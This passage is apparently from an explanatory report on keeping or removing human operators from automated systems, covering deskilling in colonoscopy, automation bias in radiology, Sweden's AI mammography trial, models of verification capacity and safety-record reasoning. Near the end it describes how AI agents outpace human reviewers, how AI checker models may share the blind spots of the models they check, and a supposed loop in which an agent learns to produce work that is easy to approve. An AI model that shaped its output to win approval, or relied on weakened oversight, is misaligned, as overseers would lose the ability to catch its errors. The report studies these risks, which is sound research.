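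However, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in the same months, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterward, including those done with and without its help. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but this adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences between the patients.

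We cannot tell from the colonoscopies done with the software's help whether the doctors got worse. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, compared with 22.4 per cent of those done without help in the same months and 28.4 per cent of those done before the software was introduced. We would expect this pattern if the doctors had got worse and the software made up about half of the loss, but also if the doctors were as good as ever, the patients had fewer adenomas, and the software helped about as much as it usually does.

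There are other reasons for caution. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The decline was also steepest at the center with the highest starting detection rate, which fell by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good first period could produce such a fall by chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the change.

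Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for 28 years, and these doctors still did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on such software may be less motivated and focused without it. That is closer to complacency than to deskilling, and should be much easier to reverse.

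The study also raises a problem for the trials that favoured the software, which compare colonoscopies with and without it, often performed by the same doctors. If using the software makes doctors less careful when they work without it, the comparison exaggerates the benefit. In Poland the software seemed to raise detection by 2.9 percentage points within the later months, but detection with it was still 3.1 percentage points lower than before anyone used it. Zhou replies that the argument needs evidence from each trial's design, including whether the doctors in the unaided group had ever used the software.

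### No lasting loss in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial better suited to finding a lasting loss of skill. Yuichi Mori, a specialist in AI for colonoscopy, worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without the software, then with it, then without it again.

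| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Software during the final measurement | Still in use on other days | Withdrawn |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer, confirmed in the laboratory | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, as judged by the doctor |
| Rate before the software | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Unaided rate afterwards | 22.4% | 30.0% |
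| Change in the odds of a detection | −31% (−47 to −11) | −5% (−18 to +11) |

The less experienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The software raised their detection rate from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had it. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, but most of the apparent gain over the starting rate disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor had done each colonoscopy, because the doctors who did most of the later ones had found more polyps from the start. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, at 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after.

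The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The experienced Norwegians are the fairest match for the Polish doctors, and the margin of error in their results is wide enough to include a fall of about five points. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so the trial would have missed a decline confined to them. The Polish decline may have been of this kind, because doctors found the same number of advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, in both periods.

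Timing may explain more of the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish doctors were still using the software on some days when researchers measured their work without it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade after doctors stop using the software, which fits the idea that the Polish doctors had become less attentive but not less able. The experienced Norwegians had also each done about 180 colonoscopies with the software, compared with about 40 in the Polish figures, although the Polish figures leave out screening examinations and the first 100 colonoscopies at each center. If using the software reduced skill, the Norwegians' greater use should have done more damage.

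The trial is weak evidence either way for the less experienced group. They were still learning, and their final unaided colonoscopies came on average 17 months after their first ones, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. Among experienced doctors, the trial makes a large, lasting loss unlikely after some months of use. It provides no evidence about ten years of use, or about doctors who have never worked without the software.

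Later work has not resolved the disagreement. Pedersen and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held up over three years, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. As with the earlier work, the result is hard to interpret because doctors get better over time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with the software did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the findings on deskilling inconsistent, which seems right.

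### Radiologists and wrong advice

A doctor whose skill is intact may still defer to the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested this on 27 radiologists. Each radiologist used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a rating that the researchers had written but presented as the output of a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

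| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Correct overall, at 28 right and 12 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two and the mix of advice in the test. The middle column is a directly measured catch rate, which is c in the opening section's formula. Even the best group failed to catch more than half of the supposed machine's errors.

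The radiologists also rejected good advice, giving a different rating in about a fifth of the cases where the suggested one was right. This corresponds to h, the errors that operators add. The imaginary AI was right 70 per cent of the time, so anyone who copied it without looking would have beaten the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups and roughly matched the very experienced one. By the test from the opening section, only the most experienced radiologists prevented more errors than they caused, and the margin was small.

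These numbers should not be applied to hospitals. A different rating on the scale is often a minor disagreement and does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. The advice in the experiment was wrong on 12 of 40 images, an error rate no clinical system has, and nobody's health depended on the answers. The experiment also compared wrong advice with right advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without advice.

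Another study reviewed by Sánchez did include that comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. Among cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers typically found 71 per cent when working alone but only 39 per cent when they had the AI. The absence of a prompt was enough to lower detection. The study had few readers, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But this failure matters most for a backstop, since the reader is there to find what the software misses.

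Teaching doctors about the problem may not be enough. In a randomized trial, 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately about written cases when a chatbot's advice contained planted errors. Because every doctor had taken the course, we can't tell whether it reduced the harm. In another experiment, the same bad advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so a second human reader who knows the first one's opinion might also be less independent than they seem.

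### Replacing the second reader in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a partial removal of human readers by having software replace the second reader for most women. Human readers remained responsible for the final decision. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. Sánchez summarizes the results.

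Reading work fell by 44.2 per cent. If every mammogram still had at least one human reader, there were about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, and nearly nine in ten women had a single reader. Yet the service found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under double reading. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the software did not cause more healthy women to be wrongly flagged.

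The researchers also waited to count interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, because finding more cancers at screening does not prove that fewer dangerous ones were missed. The rate, reported in 2026, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the true rate with the software could be up to 18 per cent higher than under double reading, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse. The software group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the double-reading group.

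The software group had 1.4 more cancers detected per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening, or perhaps never. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that treating them does only harm. The trial did not measure this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Still, MASAI is the best evidence in medicine that a system can lose an operator without becoming less safe. Its readers encountered the software's errors at their natural rate in real work, so its results include the effects of any automation bias they had. The laboratory studies show that this bias exists, but it did not outweigh the benefits, at least in this program and with this software.

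But the trial removed one of two readers, and the one who stayed had probably learned the job before the software arrived. Bainbridge had the same worry about plants that ran on the skills of former manual operators. A service that reads 44 per cent less could keep all its radiologists, but each would get much less practice. It could instead keep each radiologist as busy as before by employing fewer of them, which would leave fewer to call on when the software is unavailable. The interval cancers in a single trial would not reveal either effect.

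Medicine has gone further with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that screened 900 people with diabetes without a specialist checking its readings at the time. It detected 87.2 per cent of cases, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of people without the disease. Both results met the targets agreed with the US regulator. Whether a specialist would have caught the missed cases depends on the specialist and on whether the patients would have seen one at all.

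### Why better software can leave weaker reserves

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) offers a reason to expect the loss of skill to grow as software improves. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They model an organization that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors and must decide how much to spend on keeping its people skilled.

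Suppose the software misses 20 cancers in every 1,000 patients who have one, and a well-trained reader would find half of those. Her training then saves 10 patients. If better software misses only two, the same training saves one patient but costs just as much. A hospital that weighs costs against benefits will therefore train its readers less. That decision is reasonable while the software works, but it leaves the hospital badly prepared if the software fails.

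In the model, each source of evidence has a score, and the scores are added together. The total determines how many errors the organization detects while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the sound cases. The organization chooses the amount of human skill that minimizes its total costs, including all the harm from errors it misses.

| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| What untrained people can see | 0.25 | 0.25 |
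| Human skill the organization keeps | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| The checker | 2.25 | 16 |
| Total while the checker works | 7.62 | 16.73 |
| Errors detected while it works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Total when it first fails | 5.37 | 0.73 |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The organization with the stronger checker stops routine practice altogether. When the checker fails, the organization's staff do little better than untrained people, who would detect about 13 per cent of errors. The organization begins retraining at once, and after ten periods it is only 6 points behind the one that had the weaker checker.

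All these figures come from a model with invented parameters, and nobody has measured them in practice. They show that the effect can be large without anyone being lazy or careless, since the managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it. They may even be right to accept it, because averaged over working periods and interruptions, the organization with the stronger checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weaker checker. During interruptions, however, the organization with the stronger checker misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent for the other.

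The argument depends on skill and software being substitutes. If experts get more out of a good tool than novices do, improving the tool may make expertise more valuable, and the argument can fail. Gan and Gan prove that skill and software are substitutes whenever the organization tolerates a false-alarm rate above about 2.3 per cent. Breast screening tolerates fewer false alarms, about 1.5 per cent in MASAI. Their conclusion still holds there if the software could find at least half of the errors without a trained reader, which good mammography software probably can.

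There is little empirical evidence for the mechanism. Gan and Gan cite the Polish study as the closest observation in medicine, but note that it does not separate lost skill from changes in effort or patients. It also does not fit the model well, because the Polish doctors kept practising unaided. The Norwegian doctors' conditions were closer to the model's, since they used the software throughout their middle phase, and they showed no clear loss. But that phase lasted only months, and their clinics had not responded to good software by cutting back on training.

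An interruption would also do less harm in some kinds of screening than in others. A breast-screening service that loses its software for a week can usually hold the mammograms until the software is working again, and Gan and Gan count such a delay as a legitimate substitute for human reserves. A service could also accept more false alarms for a while. In the model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent increases detection at the start of an interruption from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, but no breast-screening program could recall a fifth of healthy women for long.

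Neither response helps if nobody notices the failure. Sánchez recounts how hundreds of US hospitals adopted a program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently tested it. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the cases, and 88 per cent of its alarms were false. Doctors had been using it all along, but each saw only one alert at a time, which made it hard to notice that the program missed most cases.

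To prevent a hidden decline, Gan and Gan propose that organizations set a minimum detection rate for staff working without the tool and test them regularly. The test cases should be new to the reader and have known answers, and the testers should count false alarms as well as misses, because a reader could avoid misses by flagging every case. Scoring the software alone on the same cases would show whether it has got worse. In the model, requiring staff to detect half of all errors unaided adds nothing to costs with weaker checkers, because the organization already meets the requirement, but adds about 15 per cent with the strongest checker.

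The minimum must also allow for the time retraining takes. Suppose a team loses 10 per cent of its skill in each period, and new training starts to help only after four. To stay above the minimum until then, the team must begin about 37 per cent above it (1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37). Retraining people after the software has failed does not help the patients examined before the training takes effect.

Aviation and nuclear power already require recent practice, but their rules count hours or landings. The proposed test would measure what people can still find. It would be fairly easy to run for mammography, since readers could take it on stored images of women whose later health is known. Colonoscopy is harder to test because part of the skill is moving the camera. Switching the software off on certain days, as the Polish centers did, would give a running measure of unaided detection, but patients examined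 on those days would go without any help the software provides.

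## What the cases share and where they differ

Depending on the case, operators prevent accidents that are already developing, check a machine's conclusions before anyone acts on them, or restore service after a failure.

| Case | Operator's job | Catch rate | Accidents operators caused | Replacement | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Prevent: take over from faulty automation | Unknown; one of three crews survived the MCAS fault | Unknown; analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents | None; airlines still fly with two pilots | No removal yet |
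| Missile warning | Check: compare warnings with sensor data | Unknown; officers rejected the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 | None known | None; engineers added automatic checks | No removal known |
| Power grids and cloud services | Recover: restore service | Not a useful measure; recovery took about 6 hours in Ukraine and 14.5 at AWS | Unknown | Automatic switches and repair software for routine faults | Up to 51% less time without power in ordinary faults; unknown for attacks |
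| Fraud detection and moderation | Check: examine flagged cases | Unknown | Unknown; Michigan later reversed 44% of findings that involved staff | Automatic decisions, with appeals afterwards | Michigan reversed 85% of automatic findings; YouTube's reinstatements almost quadrupled |
| Robotaxis | Prevent: take over from the software | 57% of contacts, by Waymo's simulation | Unknown | Better software, and remote staff who answer questions | About 0.3 airbag crashes per million miles, as before |
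| Driverless trains | Prevent: watch signals, doors and track | Unknown | Unknown; staff caused the Kuala Lumpur collision | Automatic braking, platform doors, control-room staff | Unknown |
| Medical screening | Check: read images | 20–46% of wrong ratings, in one experiment | Unknown in practice; doctors departed from a fifth of correct ratings in the same experiment | Software instead of most second readings in Sweden | More cancers found, and no clear change in those missed |

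Robotaxis are the only case with a catch rate from ordinary work, which Schwall and colleagues estimated for one company's cars in one area. No case has a published rate of accidents caused by operators in ordinary work. We therefore can't check directly whether operators prevent more accidents than they cause, although airline pilots very likely do.

Removing staff went badly in fraud detection, while Waymo's crash rate stayed about level and Swedish screening seems to have improved. These cases aren't a random sample, because companies have more reason to publish their figures when removal goes well, and courts and inquiries tend to examine the cases where it went badly. The table therefore can't show the average effect of removing people, but it does suggest when an old safety record is worth relying on.

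### When a clean record carries over

A record earned with operators is good evidence about operation without them under four conditions:

1. Somebody has counted the operators' catches and corrected the record for them.
2. Whatever replaces the operators fails independently of the system.
3. The system can reach a safe state when something goes wrong.
4. People go on using the system at a similar scale and in similar conditions.

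Waymo met the counting condition by replaying its safety drivers' takeovers. Aviation mostly doesn't meet it. For example, the crew's success on Lion Air 043 would have gone almost unnoticed if the plane's next flight had not crashed.

A count of interventions does not show how many were necessary. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a car's next planned movement or intervene. If the monitor allows the movement, later sensor data can show whether that was right. If it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To find out, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, as Waymo did for its safety drivers' takeovers.

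The log also has to distinguish kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log of 50,000 decisions with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If it recorded only the total of four errors, a reader couldn't tell whether all four were missed dangers. The two researchers show that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Their method assumes that the reconstructions are correct, though, and Schwall and colleagues call Waymo's replays informative but not definitive.

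Six Japanese operators met the independence condition by having their driverless trains compare several sources of direction information. The Yokohama train did not meet it, because its detector for backward running shared a cable with the motors.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure independence. The paper is about AI models that write software and other models that check it, but the relation applies to any system and its checker:

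share of cases in which a fault gets through = average fault rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the system and the checker tend to fail in the same situations. Testers can detect this by comparing how often the checker misses the system's own errors with how often it misses independently planted ones. Suppose a system errs in 1 per cent of cases and its checker misses 10 per cent of planted errors. If the two fail independently, 1 case in 1,000 ends in an uncaught error. If the checker misses half of the system's own errors, 5 in 1,000 do, and testers who used only planted errors would not have detected the difference.

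Ghanem argues that AI models trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, so buying the checker from a different company doesn't guarantee independence. Ghanem calls this a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured it across models that write, defend and attack software. But people with similar training have the same problem. In an experiment Ghanem cites, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written separately to one specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A person who sees the machine's answer first also becomes less independent of it, which fits the finding that British mammography readers missed more cancers when the software had not marked them.

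Metros usually have a safe state to fall back on, and missile warning doesn't. Robotaxis are in between, as the stopped cars in San Francisco showed. A safe state also reduces how much engineers have to show from the safety record. If stopping is harmless, they need good evidence that the system will recognize trouble and stop, but not that it can handle every kind of trouble.

The Swedish trial and Robodebt differed in scale and conditions. The trial tested the software in an ordinary screening program, with the usual women and radiologists. It also compared the new arrangement directly with the old one, so it hardly depended on the earlier record. Robodebt was meant to handle in a week what officers had handled in a year, and it moved on to weaker cases, so its earlier record was poor evidence of what would follow.

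Reliability researchers use the term *bootstrapping confidence* for expanding a system's use in steps as safe experience accumulates. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much further a system can operate before its chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. They call this amount the confidence horizon. More safe operation extends it, but a larger fleet uses it up faster. If the record supports another million miles and each car drives 50,000 miles a year, ten cars would take two years to reach the limit, while 1,000 cars would take about a week. After that, the company would be relying on whatever confidence it had gained during that week.

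Bishop and colleagues contrast cars sold by the million for use on any public road with self-driving metro trains, which run in small numbers in a protected environment. A metro's past safety record is therefore a better guide to its future safety than a car's. Waymo's case is less straightforward because it expanded slowly but has changed its software since 2019. Its record from that year could not show that today's cars are safe, and the evidence that they are comes mostly from driverless miles.

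If a condition isn't met, the old record can't show whether removing the operators is safe, and the company needs other evidence.

### How reliability researchers treat supervised testing

When a safety driver is present, the accident record reflects the performance of both the car and the driver. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* why judging the car by how often the driver has to take over doesn't solve this problem, even though takeovers are much more common than serious crashes.

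Some takeovers are unnecessary, perhaps because the driver is nervous or the ride is uncomfortable. Sometimes neither the car nor the driver recognizes a danger, and luck prevents a crash. A low takeover rate can therefore mean that the car is good or that the driver is missing dangers. Zhao and colleagues also warn that using the rate as a safety score would encourage companies to improve the score instead of the car. A company could lower its rate by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene.

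Complacency will probably also lower the catch rate as the car gets better. The remaining faults will be of different kinds, and may be harder for a person to catch. This expectation is based on research into automation, and the paper doesn't measure the size of the effect. But it means that a company can't measure its drivers' catch rate once and apply the result to later versions of the software.

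A long downward trend in takeovers can also hide a flaw in the latest version, which is the one that matters for safety. Most updates may improve a car while one makes it much worse, and a forecast based on the trend will not reflect the bad update until the next failure.

Direct evidence takes a very long time to collect. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculate how far self-driving cars must drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are at least as safe as the average American driver. A standard calculation gives 275 million miles. If assessors already have 90 per cent confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than the average driver, 69 million miles are enough. If they start with only 10 per cent confidence, they need 476 million.

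Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system, separate from the main driving software and able to bring the car to a safe stop, could provide strong initial confidence in the car's safety. Engineers can check such a system by conventional methods, which do not yet work for the machine-learning software that drives the car.

### A thousand dangerous faults

Suppose an automated system has 1,000 dangerous faults in a year. Its operators stop 990 of them and cause no accidents themselves, so the public sees ten accidents. If nothing else changes, the number of accidents depends on the catch rate as follows:

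| Catch rate | Faults stopped | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990 | 10 |
| 95% | 950 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Operators who catch 95 per cent of faults allow five times as many accidents as those who catch 99 per cent, so complacency and deskilling can matter even if they reduce performance only slightly. Removing operators who catch 99 per cent of faults, without replacing them, increases the number of accidents a hundredfold.

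Removing the operators gradually would reveal the problem with fewer accidents. If the company removed them from 1% of uses, it would expect about ten accidents a year in those uses, compared with one every ten years if the operators had stayed. Ten accidents may still be unacceptable if each could kill hundreds of people.

Counting only the ten accidents greatly overstates the system's safety, but counting all 990 interventions as catches would understate it. Suppose a replay showed that only 99 of the interventions had been necessary. The system would then have 109 dangerous faults a year, and its operators would be catching 91 per cent of them. Removing the operators would lead to about 109 accidents a year, many more than ten but far fewer than 1,000. This correction can be very large, since more than 99.9 per cent of the takeovers in Waymo's study turned out to be harmless.

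The record can also understate the system's safety. Suppose operators caused eight of ten recorded accidents, and the other two came from the system's only dangerous faults, which the operators missed. Without operators there would have been two accidents, so the record makes the system look five times as dangerous as it is.

In the seven cases, there is better evidence that records kept under human supervision overstate the safety of automated systems than that they understate it. When Waymo simulated what its 2019 cars would have done if their drivers had not intervened, the contact rate more than doubled. The clearest evidence for understatement is the experiment in which inexperienced radiologists did worse than the AI that advised them. Understatement may still be more common than it appears, since hardly anyone has counted the accidents that supervisors cause.

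Removing operators can also replace one kind of human error with another. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) cites Parasuraman and Riley's point that automation may reduce operators' errors but leave a system more exposed to its designers' errors. In the example, the eight operator-caused accidents would disappear, but designers would have to automate everything useful the operators had done, and any mistakes in that work would add dangerous faults. MCAS and the Yokohama train both failed because of decisions designers had made years earlier.

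### Systems too fast for people to check

Some faults, like the false command on Qantas 72, develop too quickly for anyone to stop. Some systems make so many decisions that a person could check only a tiny share of them, and others make decisions that a person can't easily judge even with plenty of time.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents create all of these difficulties. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. It produces plans, actions and intermediate results faster than its user can meaningfully review them. Slowing it down would not fully solve this, because the user may still not be able to tell why it chose a particular tool or changed its plan. Most agents are much more general than the systems in the seven cases, so agents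 are only a rough guide to what will happen with narrow systems.

If operators can't catch a certain kind of fault, keeping them prevents no accidents from that fault and adds the accidents they cause themselves. This partly supports the argument from a clean record. Operators can't have been hiding faults they were unable to stop, so a good record on those faults is due to the machine and its automatic protections. But this reasoning doesn't apply to slower faults, which the same operators may have been catching all along.

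The usual reply is that separate automated protection can act where people are too slow, as the F-16's ground-collision system does. In software security, Ghanem reports that the finalists in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of those they found. The rules barred human help during the contest.

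However, an automated monitor's catch rate depends on the system it monitors, just as a person's does. Engineers might hope to measure the monitor's catch rate once, then multiply the share it misses by the rate at which the main system creates dangerous situations. That would be much cheaper than testing the whole vehicle after every update. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this idea on a simulated car:

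1. A neural network drove the car. The researchers saved copies of the network at several stages of its training.
2. They ran each copy on the same set of trips without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived.
3. They replayed the recorded trips with the monitor, which used a separate laser sensor to detect obstacles. In the last two seconds before each crash, it was able to brake.
4. They counted how many of the crashes the monitor prevented.

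Further training of the network sometimes made the monitor less effective. The researchers also found that the network, considered alone, could become safer while the car as a whole became less safe. This can happen if training removes the dangerous situations that the monitor handled well and leaves the ones it handles badly. In the thousand-fault example, if engineers halve the dangerous faults to 500 but the catch rate falls from 99 to 97 per cent, accidents rise from 10 to 15.

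The simulated car was primitive, and the study left out accidents caused by false alarms, such as being hit from behind after braking for no reason. The study shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in real cars. Still, it gives reason to doubt that using a separate automated monitor will remove the need to test the driving system and monitor together. If a company replaces its safety drivers with a monitor, its safety record still reflects the combined performance of the two systems.

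No faster check will catch an error in the specification. Ghanem argues that different models, conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, but that all of them check the system against a specification that may itself be wrong. In Robodebt, for example, the software averaged people's incomes as its designers intended, so an automated check that it was following its instructions would have found nothing wrong. Ghanem would therefore keep people to decide what the system should do, take responsibility for it, and halt it as a last resort. Of these tasks, only the halt requires a person to keep up with the machine.

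### Whether people are being withdrawn

The seven cases show no single trend. The human role has shrunk at Waymo, on driverless metros and in the Swedish trial. Airlines have kept two pilots, while Michigan, YouTube and the Australian government removed people and then at least partly reversed the change. Reversal is easier when people who know the work are still available and the wrong decisions can be undone.

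Mitchell and colleagues describe a less visible kind of withdrawal, in which people remain formally in charge but stop checking effectively. They argue that overseeing AI agents itself weakens the abilities that oversight needs. They base this partly on observations of how people work with agents. Users report approving one request after another until they stop paying attention, and experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions, but this does not establish that they would miss an agent's mistakes.

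The other claims by Mitchell and colleagues are predictions. They expect users to lose more control as agents spread. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve poor work, developers train the next system on those approvals, and that system learns to produce work that is easy to approve. Each step is plausible, but they present the loop as a potential risk and have not observed it. They also do not count how many agents now work without a reviewer or show how that number has changed.

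One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned not to trust everything a search engine found. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long task. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The difference between the tasks does make adaptation harder. But present complaints about fatigue can't show that people will fail to adapt over several years, especially if developers design better ways to review the work.

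Organizations could collect the missing evidence fairly easily. Mitchell and colleagues suggest recording whether reviewers spend less time on each decision while approving the same share, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers find them. The planted errors are especially useful because a falling rejection rate could mean either that the agent has improved or that the reviewer has stopped looking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring amounts to workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure.

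The few available counts show that it matters which people an organization counts. Gan and Gan examined ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where reviewers assess papers and area chairs weigh the reviews. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8 per cent and the number of reviewers more than doubled, so review capacity seemed to have grown. But the number of area chairs rose by only 31.9 per cent, and their average load increased from 11.6 papers to 14.1. A company that reported only its total number of reviewers could hide the same kind of shortage, although ICLR itself is not a case of automation.

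Even aviation regulators have had trouble measuring how much practice operators get. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, worried about pilots' manual skills, encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency had no process for making sure pilots kept those skills and could not easily find out how often they flew by hand.
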